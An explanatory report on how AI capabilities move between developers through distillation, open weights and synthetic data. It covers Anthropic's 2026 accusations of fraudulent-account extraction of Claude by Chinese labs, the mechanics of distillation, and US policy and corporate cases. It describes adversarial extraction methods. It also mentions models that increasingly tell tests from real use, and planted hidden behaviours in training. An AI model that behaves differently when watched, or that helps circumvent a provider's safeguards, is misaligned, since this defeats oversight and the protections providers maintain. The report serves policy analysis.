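# Importing AI capabilities built under weaker safety rules: distillation, open weights and synthetic data

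## What it means to import an AI capability

A country or company imports an AI capability when it gains an ability that others developed elsewhere under different rules. The ability may be writing software, reading medical images or finding security holes in a network. An importer can train its own model on a foreign model's answers, download and adapt a foreign model, or train on data that a foreign model generated. This matters to regulators because AI safety rules mostly bind developers within a territory, and to laboratories because a company's safety policy binds only that company.

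A case from early 2026 has all the parts of an import. The American laboratory Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, which have safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. In February Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using hundreds of fraudulent accounts to hold more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in order to improve its own models. Three American security agencies made a similar charge against Moonshot and others in September, as CyberScoop reported. Moonshot has also released Kimi K2.5, a model anyone can download. In March Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, launched Composer 2, a model that writes and repairs software. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 as the starting point after internal tests and then trained it further, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report*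 (2026). Cursor did not mention Kimi in the launch announcement and confirmed the connection only after users spotted references to it, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

One link in this chain is uncertain because Anthropic did not say which Kimi model was trained on the exchanges, so Composer 2 may not have gained anything from Claude. Moonshot described the last step, Cursor's use of its model, as part of an authorized commercial partnership, in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reposted. If every link holds, an ability that an American laboratory had developed and restricted went to China, passed through a stage of development that no American safety rule governed, and came back inside an American product.

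### Weights, training and safeguards

A modern AI model is a network of simple computing units arranged in layers. Its weights are numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next, and together they determine how the model responds to a question. Kimi K2.5 has about 1.04 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them for each piece of text. Training sets the weights automatically. A program shows the network an example, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process over billions or trillions of examples.

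*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the model for use. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images.

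A trained model is stored as a file of weights. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run and fine-tune the model without asking its developer. When a developer publishes the file, the model is called "open-weight". The term means less than "open source", since most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to produce a model's weights. Legislators use it as a rough sign of how capable a model is likely to be, and some legal duties begin above a set amount, called a compute threshold. The total is simple to calculate in principle when one company makes the whole model, but harder for Composer 2, which Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi base. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the finished model came from that base, which means Cursor used roughly three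 times as much compute as Moonshot had. That is a lot for an adaptation, and more than the term "fine-tuning" usually suggests.

Safeguards are measures meant to keep an AI system from causing harm. Some are trained into the weights, as when a developer fine-tunes a model to refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen. Others operate outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous questions and answers, or monitoring that flags suspicious accounts. A laboratory that sells access over the internet uses both kinds, but the filters and monitoring run on its own servers, so they aren't transferred when someone else imports the capability.

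### Three routes

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer needs the teacher's outputs but not its weights, so even a model with private weights can serve as a teacher.

With open weights, the importer gets the full capability by downloading and running the model, and trains it further only if it needs adapting to a particular purpose. A growing number of American companies now build on Chinese models this way.

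Synthetic data is training data that a model generated. Developers use it where human writing is scarce or costly, and they may get it in a collection that someone else put together. Training on that collection can pass on behaviors and capabilities from a model that the developer did not choose or cannot identify.

Distillation and synthetic data overlap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI developers, lists synthetic data generation among the methods of distillation. In this method, a developer feeds chosen prompts to a strong model, collects the responses and fine-tunes a second model on the pairs. The useful distinction is the developer's aim. Distillation means picking a teacher model in order to copy it, while a developer whose training set happens to contain model-written text is using synthetic data. A capability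 can also be imported by one route and then another, as it would have been in the Composer case, with distillation first and open weights second.

None of the routes is improper in itself. Laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and many open-weight licences permit commercial use. The Frontier Model Forum reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for copying that is covert or breaks the terms on which the teacher model's owner sells access. Even a lawful capability import may let an ability bypass a safety rule.

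The term excludes two related cases. A company that rents access to a model on a foreign server can use the capability, but the foreign provider still holds it, can change it or switch it off, and sells into the customer's market, so it can be regulated there. Stealing closed weights would have much the same effects as downloading open ones, but it is a matter for security and criminal law.

### Process rules and product rules

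AI safety rules come in two forms, and imports affect them very differently. Process rules cover how a system is made, such as a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities while it is still in training. Product rules cover what the finished system does, wherever it was made, such as a rule that no chatbot on sale to the public may give working instructions for making a nerve agent.

Existing law takes both approaches. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats the European Union's AI Act as a clear case of regulation by process and standards, since the Act sorts systems into classes and prescribes documentation and oversight for each. The Union's revised Product Liability Directive focuses instead on the product. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains that the directive classes software, including AI, as a product, and that a commercial supplier can be liable for harm caused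 by a defect even if the supplier was not at fault. In 1986, the American government explicitly chose between the two approaches for genetic engineering, deciding to judge the organism rather than the technique used to make it.

Each form has gaps that the other can fill. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* objects to the European approach because a developer can document the known biases in its training data but probably cannot foresee how the risks will differ between a bank that uses the model in Frankfurt and one that uses it in London. Rules on the finished product come too late for some dangers. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most advanced models, has requirements begin during training at the latest, because a thief could steal the model as soon as training starts. It also warns against relying on process alone, because a firm could put its model through safety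 training to satisfy the inspectors, then undo the training and sell the more dangerous version.

Imports undermine process rules first, for practical reasons. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that domestic rules bind a foreign provider only when it sells into the country or operates there, and a developer that trains a model abroad and posts the weights online may do neither. Training is also over by the time of the import, so no one can still meet a duty to pause halfway and run tests. Nor can the importing country repeat the training under supervision, because that would require the original data and code, which the developer has usually withheld, and for a leading model it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

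The importer can then only inspect the model after the fact, and the weights don't record which tests the developer ran, who had access to the servers or where the training text came from. The developer's account may help, but Bengio and colleagues find that outsiders know little about how most advanced models were developed, safeguarded and evaluated. This is also true of models made in places with strict rules.

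Trade lawyers know this problem from physical goods. Steel from a low-emission furnace is physically indistinguishable from ordinary steel, and Pinder describes how panels under the world trade agreement historically refused to treat two products as different merely because they were made differently. Regulating for Globalization's *Fighting Climate Change* (2021) explains the difficulty this creates for measures aimed at production methods that leave no physical trace in the product. AI imports are also harder to intercept than steel, which arrives by ship and passes a customs officer, because weights are files that anyone can copy at once. In this respect, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, they resemble encryption software more than centrifuges. In a report that the House Homeland Security Committee published in November 2026, the chairmen of two US House committees add that a company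 can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

Product rules are easier to apply to imports, because a regulator can obtain and test the finished model wherever its developers are. But they can't fully replace rules about how models are made. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Knowing how a model was made gives a regulator a second source of information, but regulators usually lose it when a capability is imported.

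### What "weaker rules" can mean

Saying that a model comes from a place with weaker rules can mean at least five things, and how much an importer can repair depends on which one applies.

The foreign developer may not have tested for dangerous capabilities. This is the easiest omission to fix because the importer can run the tests later, but by the time it finds a danger, the weights may already be public and impossible to recall.

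The model's original developer may have built no safeguards. An importer can add filters and refusals to its own product, but not to the copies of the model that other people have downloaded.

Poor security at the foreign laboratory is harder to deal with. Theft hardly matters once a model's weights are public, but tampering still does. An intruder who reached the training data or the code could have planted a hidden behaviour, and the importer would have to find it without knowing what to look for.

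The developer may also have gathered its data unlawfully, for instance by copying private records. This is where the AI case is closest to the steel example, because the wrong was done when the data was gathered, and it remains even if the model passes every test of its behavior.

Finally, the rules may be different rather than weaker overall, so "weaker" is only meaningful when applied to a specific subject. Anthropic reports that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from forbidden topics. A developer under that kind of pressure has less freedom on political topics than an American one, whatever its duties on weapons or hacking.

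Country of origin is therefore a poor guide to any of the five. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth. A foreign laboratory may test more than its law requires, and a foreign law may demand things that the importing country's law does not. A strict country can also be home to a firm that is too small for its rules to cover, or that ignores them. Most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues observe that some developers have promised to secure their weights against criminal gangs and disloyal staff while others have made no public promise. The useful comparison is between what a particular developer did with a particular model and what the importer's own rules would have required.

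### The question for countries and for laboratories

Suppose a country forbids its developers to train a certain kind of model without testing it for dangerous abilities, and a laboratory abroad trains one without the tests and publishes it. If companies in the strict country may build on the model freely, the country imports the capability anyway, and the rule mainly handicaps the developers who obeyed it. If they may not, someone has to identify the model even when it has been renamed, and the country loses any benefits the model would have brought. The country could instead allow the import on certain conditions, such as tests on the finished model, a declaration of its origin, or liability for the company that brings it in. Each condition gives the importer a duty that the rule originally placed on the developer.

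A laboratory with a strict policy of its own faces the same choice on a smaller scale. It has to decide whether its staff may fine-tune an outside model that would have failed that policy, or train on text that such a model generated. A competitor may also copy a capability from the laboratory's paid service and offer it in a product without the safeguards.

Both versions raise a moral question as well as a practical one: whether a party that refuses to do a certain kind of work may profit when others do it. This question arose in research ethics long before it arose in AI, under the name "ethics dumping". The term means doing research abroad that would be unacceptable at home, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi extends it to importing the results.

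## Training on another model's outputs

Distillation began as a way to make AI cheaper to run. Ten networks that pool their predictions are usually more accurate than one, but running all ten every time someone speaks to a phone is too expensive. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a single "student" network to imitate the averaged predictions of a group of "teachers". They worked at Google, which owned both the teachers and the student, so they could see the probabilities behind every prediction the teachers made. A developer who distils a competitor's model usually sees only the text it produces, and much of the current dispute is about how much ability can be copied from that text.

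### Softened probabilities

A network that recognises handwritten digits computes a score for each of the ten digits. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score for digit i, qᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over all ten digits. T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a network is shown a 2 and gives a score of 10 to "2", 4 to "3" and 1 to "7". Ignoring the other digits, the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01% at a temperature of 1, and 68%, 21% and 11% at a temperature of 5.

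The higher temperature makes it easier for the student to learn that this particular 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7. Another 2 might look more like a 7. Hinton and colleagues argue that such small differences hold much of what a network has learned about how to generalise, but at the normal temperature they are too close to zero to affect the student's training. The student therefore learns from the softened probabilities and, where available, the correct answers as well. The loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce, has two parts:

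L = α · T² · H(p, q) + (1 − α) · H(y, q′)

H is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another: H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ. In the first part, p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities, both at the high temperature. In the second, y is the correct answer and q′ is the student's prediction at a temperature of 1. α sets the balance between the two parts, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the correct answers counted for much less than the teacher. Multiplying by T² compensates for the higher temperature, which shrinks the first part's influence on the student's weights by about that factor.

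They tested the method on a standard collection of digit images. A large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. Then they removed every 3 from the images used to train a student. After they adjusted a single number that set the student's general tendency to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits. An inspector who looked only at the student's training images would not have expected it to recognise 3s.

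### When only text is visible

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token it knows, picks one and moves on. A company that sells access to a model normally sends its customers the text and keeps the full set of probabilities. That rules out the 2015 method, as Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

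Developers instead fine-tune the student on a collection of prompts and the teacher's answers. They first filter out bad answers, for example by running any code or checking a calculation against a known result, and the student then learns to predict the rest one token at a time. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer y, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. Averaged over many random answers from the teacher, this equals the cross-entropy with the teacher's full probabilities at a temperature of 1. The text therefore carries the same information as the probabilities, but each answer reveals only a little of it, so the student needs many more examples. Filtering changes the result too, and can make the student better than its teacher in places, because it never learns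 from the discarded mistakes.

Prompts are often the hardest part to get. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a collection usually contains around a million prompts. The answers are much more useful if they include the teacher's reasoning. Many recent models reason at length before answering, but OpenAI did not show customers this reasoning by default, and Google stopped showing it. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek produced this kind of training data by having Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers.

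A developer who has downloaded the teacher's weights can read the probability it assigns to every possible next token and use the 2015 distillation loss directly. The developer can also have the student write an answer and the teacher score each token, so that the student learns from its own mistakes. Lambert says developers increasingly rely on versions of this technique with several teachers. Open-weight models are useful as teachers as well as for direct adaptation.

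### A teacher that grades

Developers can also use a teacher in reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a task many times, gets a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. A simple program can score mathematics answers but not a legal memo, so for the memo developers may use a stronger model to grade each attempt against a list of criteria. The student then learns the teacher's standards without copying its sentences. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, and that distillers also collect tens of thousands of tasks for their own models to practise on.

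Lambert doubts that this adds much, because grades from a model are unreliable, the strongest models are too expensive to use on that scale, and the number of samples Anthropic reported for DeepSeek was small. He thinks DeepSeek was probably running a small experiment or starting to train its own grading model. Reinforcement learning also limits how much any teacher can help, because the student has to produce its own attempts. These attempts use most of the compute, and another model's text can't replace them. As developers have relied more on reinforcement learning, the share of a model's ability that comes from copying has fallen.

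### Synthetic data at one remove

A developer can also pick up a teacher model's abilities without querying the teacher model, by training on outputs that someone else has published. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 instructions with answers, trained a small model called Alpaca on them, and posted the data online. Anyone who later trained on that data was distilling OpenAI's model, even without an OpenAI account.

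The outputs of Chinese models now enter the training data of American models in the same way. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten, Keh and colleagues, 2025) published 1.2 million reasoning examples with answers from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The American team behind Olmo 3 then used OpenThoughts data in training. Outsiders can trace this because both teams published their data, which most developers don't do.

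Model outputs collected from the web are harder to trace, since few pages are labelled as written by a model. DeepSeek told the reviewers of the paper on its R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025, that it had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged, however, that the web pages in its training data included text written by AI models. This kind of transfer makes it difficult to write a rule about distillation, because a rule limited to deliberate copying would miss it and one that ignores intent would cover nearly every model trained on recent web text.

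Capabilities extracted from a foreign model can spread between laboratories within a country. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an analysis of the Chinese industry which found that a few laboratories extract capabilities from American models, and others then adopt them through open weights and published techniques. Sanctions on named companies would not easily stop this spread.

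### What transfers and what does not

Early evidence suggested that students mostly learned to imitate their teachers' style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up its confident, well-organised style, and human raters thought their answers about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem solving, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT unless the training data had covered that kind of task.

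That result did not hold for long in reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1 and six smaller models, which it had made by fine-tuning open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. One of these, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics contest. At that size, copying a strong reasoning model worked much better than learning by trial and error. When DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-weight base with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher, it solved only 47%.

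The two findings are compatible. The 2023 students started as weaker models and were trained mostly on short finished answers. R1's students were trained on full solutions in subjects where a program could remove the wrong ones. Training on a teacher's outputs can apparently help a student use information it has already learned, but adding a large body of missing knowledge takes far more data.

The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Guha and colleagues got better students from QwQ-32B than from R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests they cared about. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) had reported a similar result for image models. Larger teachers often produced worse students because a small network could not imitate them. Lambert says the makers of open reasoning datasets still struggle to get good results from the most advanced teachers. A laboratory that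 blocks access to its best model may therefore not prevent much copying if an older or smaller model teaches just as well.

Opinions differ on how much distillation helps a large laboratory that already has a good model. Lambert thinks it helps most when a developer enters a new field. For example, on a physics benchmark where American laboratories are far ahead, a first batch of a competitor's answers would get training started but leave a great deal of work to do. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, likewise considers distillation a very good way to start training a model to reason, but not the main reason for Chinese progress. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* treats training on rivals' outputs as mainly a way to catch up, and adds that it narrows the gap only if it helps laboratories with little computing power more than those with a lot.

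A distilled model can still outperform the model it was trained on. Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, was at one point ahead of its largest, Opus, and Lambert attributes much of that lead to skilful distillation from unreleased versions of Opus.

### The accusations of February 2026

When R1 appeared, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models' reasoning. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that it had seen signs of continuing attempts (Defense One, 2026). Anthropic published a much more detailed account on February 23, describing over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. More than three quarters of the exchanges came from MiniMax, a Chinese developer of models and consumer apps.

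| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Abilities targeted | Grounds for attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording politically sensitive questions | Metadata that led to specific researchers; payment methods shared between accounts |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, interpreting images | Metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
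| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, coordinating tools | Metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic said it was highly confident about all three, and that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own services. It caught MiniMax while the exchanges were still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

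Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It competes with the three companies, and it argues in the same post that their conduct strengthens the case for limiting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported. It described its evidence without publishing the underlying records. The evidence that the companies collected the data is stronger than the evidence of how much their models improved.

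Lambert tried to estimate that. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for training a large model. For the other two companies, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. The Olmo 3 team fine-tuned its model on about 20 billion tokens. He concludes that this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, but he would not call it crucial. Much of the total may never have become training data, because developers often use many tokens to clean up a few good examples. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens before any fine-tuning, so even the high estimate is under 3% of that amount, although late-stage examples affect a model more than their number suggests.

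Moonshot and MiniMax had not formally replied by late February, according to Tiger Brokers' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*. The same article objects that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had trained their own models on large amounts of unlicensed material. Western laboratories also pay human experts to write training examples, which Beren regards as distillation from people. But those experts agreed to the work and were paid, which weakens the comparison as a defence of using fraudulent accounts.

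### Kimi K3 and the September advisory

The dispute intensified when Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in mid-July. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that the government had shown no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

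Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, making fun of the timing. Xia said that Fable 5 came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to research, distil, train and release a leading model in 15 days. But Anthropic had announced Fable 5 on June 9, about five weeks before K3 came out. That is still far too short to build a model of this size, although it may be long enough for a round of late fine-tuning. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 but could help later models.

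China's Ministry of Commerce responded on July 27 that the accusations lacked evidence and a legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It also pointed to the short time between American and Chinese releases and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) repeated the charge and widened it to six developers, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the original three. The three American security agencies said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3.

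Some of the advisory's details don't support so strong a conclusion. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025 and both American models came out after the middle of that year, so they could only have contributed to later versions. The models it lists as sources for Moonshot's training include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published under a licence that allows free use. The agencies may have better classified evidence, but the advisory does not measure how much any of the Chinese models gained from distillation. Just Security, which favours sanctions, had conceded earlier in the year that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory.

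Z.AI planned to release its next large model in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that person is right, Z.AI depended on the outputs of American models more than the sceptics would expect. But the claim rests on one anonymous source, and Z.AI released a different model, GLM-5.4, that same week.

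### Western laboratories as students

The Chinese ministry was right that copying goes both ways. Thinking Machines, an American laboratory, pre-trained its Inkling model itself but began the fine-tuning with synthetic data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Olmo 3 also used answers from Alibaba's model.

Unlike in the February accusations, Moonshot and Alibaba had published the weights, so American developers could use the models as teachers without false accounts or a breach of contract. American companies mostly keep their best models closed and forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. A Western laboratory can therefore lawfully learn from a leading Chinese model, while the reverse is usually prohibited. American companies have not always enforced their terms. Lambert recalls that academics and small American developers used to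 worry about them, but he knew of no action against any of these groups.

Like Cursor's Composer 2, Thinking Machines' Inkling may have capabilities that passed from a US lab to a Chinese one and back to a US company. If Kimi K2.5 learned from Claude, some of what Thinking Machines took from Kimi could have originated at Anthropic. Nobody has shown that this happened.

### Official responses

American officials have tried to stop unauthorised distillation without restricting legitimate distillation. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Kratsios has called the latter a "vital part" of making open models. In his memorandum of April 23, 2026, he promised to share information with American developers, help them build defences and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot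 and MiniMax.

Congress has concentrated on the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a bill to protect closed American models. It would give the government 180 days to identify those responsible for extraction and would create a public list of them. Officials would then decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. The president could also freeze their assets but would not have to. Just Security supports that discretion because the threat of sanctions gives Chinese companies a reason to stop.

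The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in April. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill*, the Center for Data Innovation (2026) agrees that existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets are probably too weak against organised extraction, but wants changes so that the bill does not discourage legitimate research. A version drafted in June as a House amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) describes ordinary distillation as legitimate and distinct from an extraction attack. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) called for its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, Johnson (2026) reports that a separate bipartisan bill from October would have NIST, the national standards agency, write guidance on the problem.

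The September advisory asked American companies to act on their own in the meantime by improving detection, sharing information with one another, and subtly changing the answers they give suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. Sharing has been slow because competitors fear breaking antitrust law, and Just Security wants the government to state clearly what information they may share. Changing answers is also risky because if a distiller published them in a dataset, other developers could unknowingly train on deliberately damaged text.

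The government has also restricted access to computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Lambert had argued in February that limits on chips would do far more than limits on distillation, which he thought almost impossible to enforce fully. According to The Business Times, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

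Most of these measures try to stop others from copying the abilities of American models. Sanctions would also affect the return of those abilities to the United States in open-weight models. As Just Security points out, freezing a Chinese laboratory's assets would raise hard legal questions for American companies that have already built products on its open weights.

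## Building on downloaded weights

American companies usually get Chinese open-weight models from Hugging Face, an American website where developers publish models, and run them on their own computers or a cloud provider's. Each step between the download and a finished product leaves outsiders with less information about where the model came from.

### From base model to product

Developers normally publish weights with a licence and a page that describes the model. The public record of a model's origin is most complete at this point, but it already has large gaps. For most models, only the developer knows what was in the training data and which tests it ran. Nvidia did release the training data for two of its Nemotron models in March 2026, according to VentureBeat.

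Downloading gives the company an exact copy of the weights. Anyone with both files can confirm that they match, but only the company, and perhaps its cloud provider, knows whether the model is in use. Download counts are a poor measure of use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) notes that a large deployment can count as a single download, while automated systems may download the same small model repeatedly.

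Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the file no longer matches the original. Some developers instead train an adapter, a small file of adjustments that works only with the base model, so its origin is easier to see. On Hugging Face, developers can tag an adapted model with the name of its base. Lambert and Brand use that tag to count adaptations, so their count leaves out untagged models and those that a company adapts but doesn't publish. The only record of an unpublished model's base may be in the company's own training files.

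Developers can also merge two models that share a base, without any further training. The simplest method averages each pair of corresponding weights:

w = λa + (1 − λ)b

Here a is a weight in the first model, b is the weight in the same position in the second, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the first model counts. If one model is good at French and the other at programming, the merged model may be fairly good at both. Every weight in the merged model is a mixture of weights from the two original models. The person who merged them knows how they were combined, but may know little about how other people made them.

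Many companies then compress the model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight less precisely. A model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on one good graphics card. The rounding changes nearly every weight slightly but usually reduces accuracy only a little.

Third parties often publish compressed copies of popular models, and developers build on those copies. Unsloth, which publishes such copies, is the third-largest source of adapted models on Hugging Face, after Alibaba's Qwen family and Google, according to figures that Constellation Research quotes from the site's August 2026 report. A developer who starts from an Unsloth copy of Qwen may name Unsloth as the base, and a reader then has to check which model Unsloth copied to trace it to Alibaba.

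The last steps, renaming the model and building it into a service, can remove what is left of the public record. Customers see only the seller's brand. The seller's engineers know which model produces the answers, and so does the hosting company if there is one. But a second company that builds on the service may know only its supplier's name, and its own customers may not even know that.

### What stays fixed after the download

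Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them. It can delete the download page, but everyone who has the weights can keep running them and passing them on. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can release a corrected version but can't install it on other people's machines. Models that others have already adapted from the old version may keep the flaw until their makers start again from the new one. The licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer has to find violators before it can enforce the terms.

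Running a model on domestic servers can keep data from the model's developer, because the computation happens wherever the file is and needs no connection to the developer. The Chinese military, for example, planned to run four developers' models on a network isolated from the internet, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). An American company can keep its customers' messages from the developer too, provided it also controls the software around the model. This was a large part of the original worry in Congress, which Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* described in April as a concern about sharing data with AI companies in China. The committee chairmen behind that inquiry now accept that American hosting substantially reduces the risk.

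The location of the servers does not affect how the developer made the model. If the developer skipped a test for dangerous abilities, used stolen records or failed to notice an intruder in its training system, that happened before the download, and running the same weights in Virginia instead of Hangzhou does not undo it.

### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

On November 20, 2026, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the chairmen of two US House committees, published a report on American companies that use Chinese models. The report contains unusually detailed information about three of the companies, but it is partisan. Both chairmen are Republicans, and their press release was titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). When the two committees wrote to Airbnb in April, at the start of the inquiry, they already described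 the conduct of Chinese laboratories as "large-scale theft" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

Most of the facts about the three companies come from their own documents, written answers and briefings, which outsiders cannot check. The chairmen call the cases "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Bot Mutiny read about 20 of the 50 pages, and in those the chairmen do not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

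Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Brian Chesky, the chief executive, has called Qwen "fast and cheap".

Another Airbnb system checks text for violations of the company's policy on price transparency. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Airbnb engineers Gibson and Elmalaha report that a small open-weight model, fine-tuned for this one task, matched the quality of leading models at about a hundredth of the cost. It also scored each text in less than a tenth of a second. Speed matters because Airbnb calls the model thousands of times a minute and does not publish a text until it has a score.

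DoorDash, the food delivery company, uses a much wider range of Chinese models. It told the committees that its engineers had tested, or at least downloaded, models from at least six Chinese developers. DoorDash had deployed 25 model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Less is public about what the models do. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists taking inventory among the three companies' uses, presumably referring to DoorDash.

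DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately. The difficulty isn't limited to Chinese models. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, Marshall (2026) surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had swapped the model in a working product, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month.

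The chairmen compare Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. DoorDash's estimate suggests the comparison is exaggerated for models that a company knows it is running, but it is more convincing for models hidden inside a supplier's product. Purchase records would not help find these hidden models, since Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none.

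Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built Composer 2 on a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and sold it under its own name. The other candidates it names, DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.AI's GLM-5, were also Chinese. Anysphere compared the models on three tests, none of which concerned safety. On a test of programming knowledge, Kimi scored 83%, GLM-5 79% and DeepSeek 69%. DeepSeek did better than Kimi on the other two, which measured how well a model could keep track of edits to a file and predict the text of Anysphere's private code. Anysphere chose Kimi because its results were generally strong and it ran efficiently on the company's systems.

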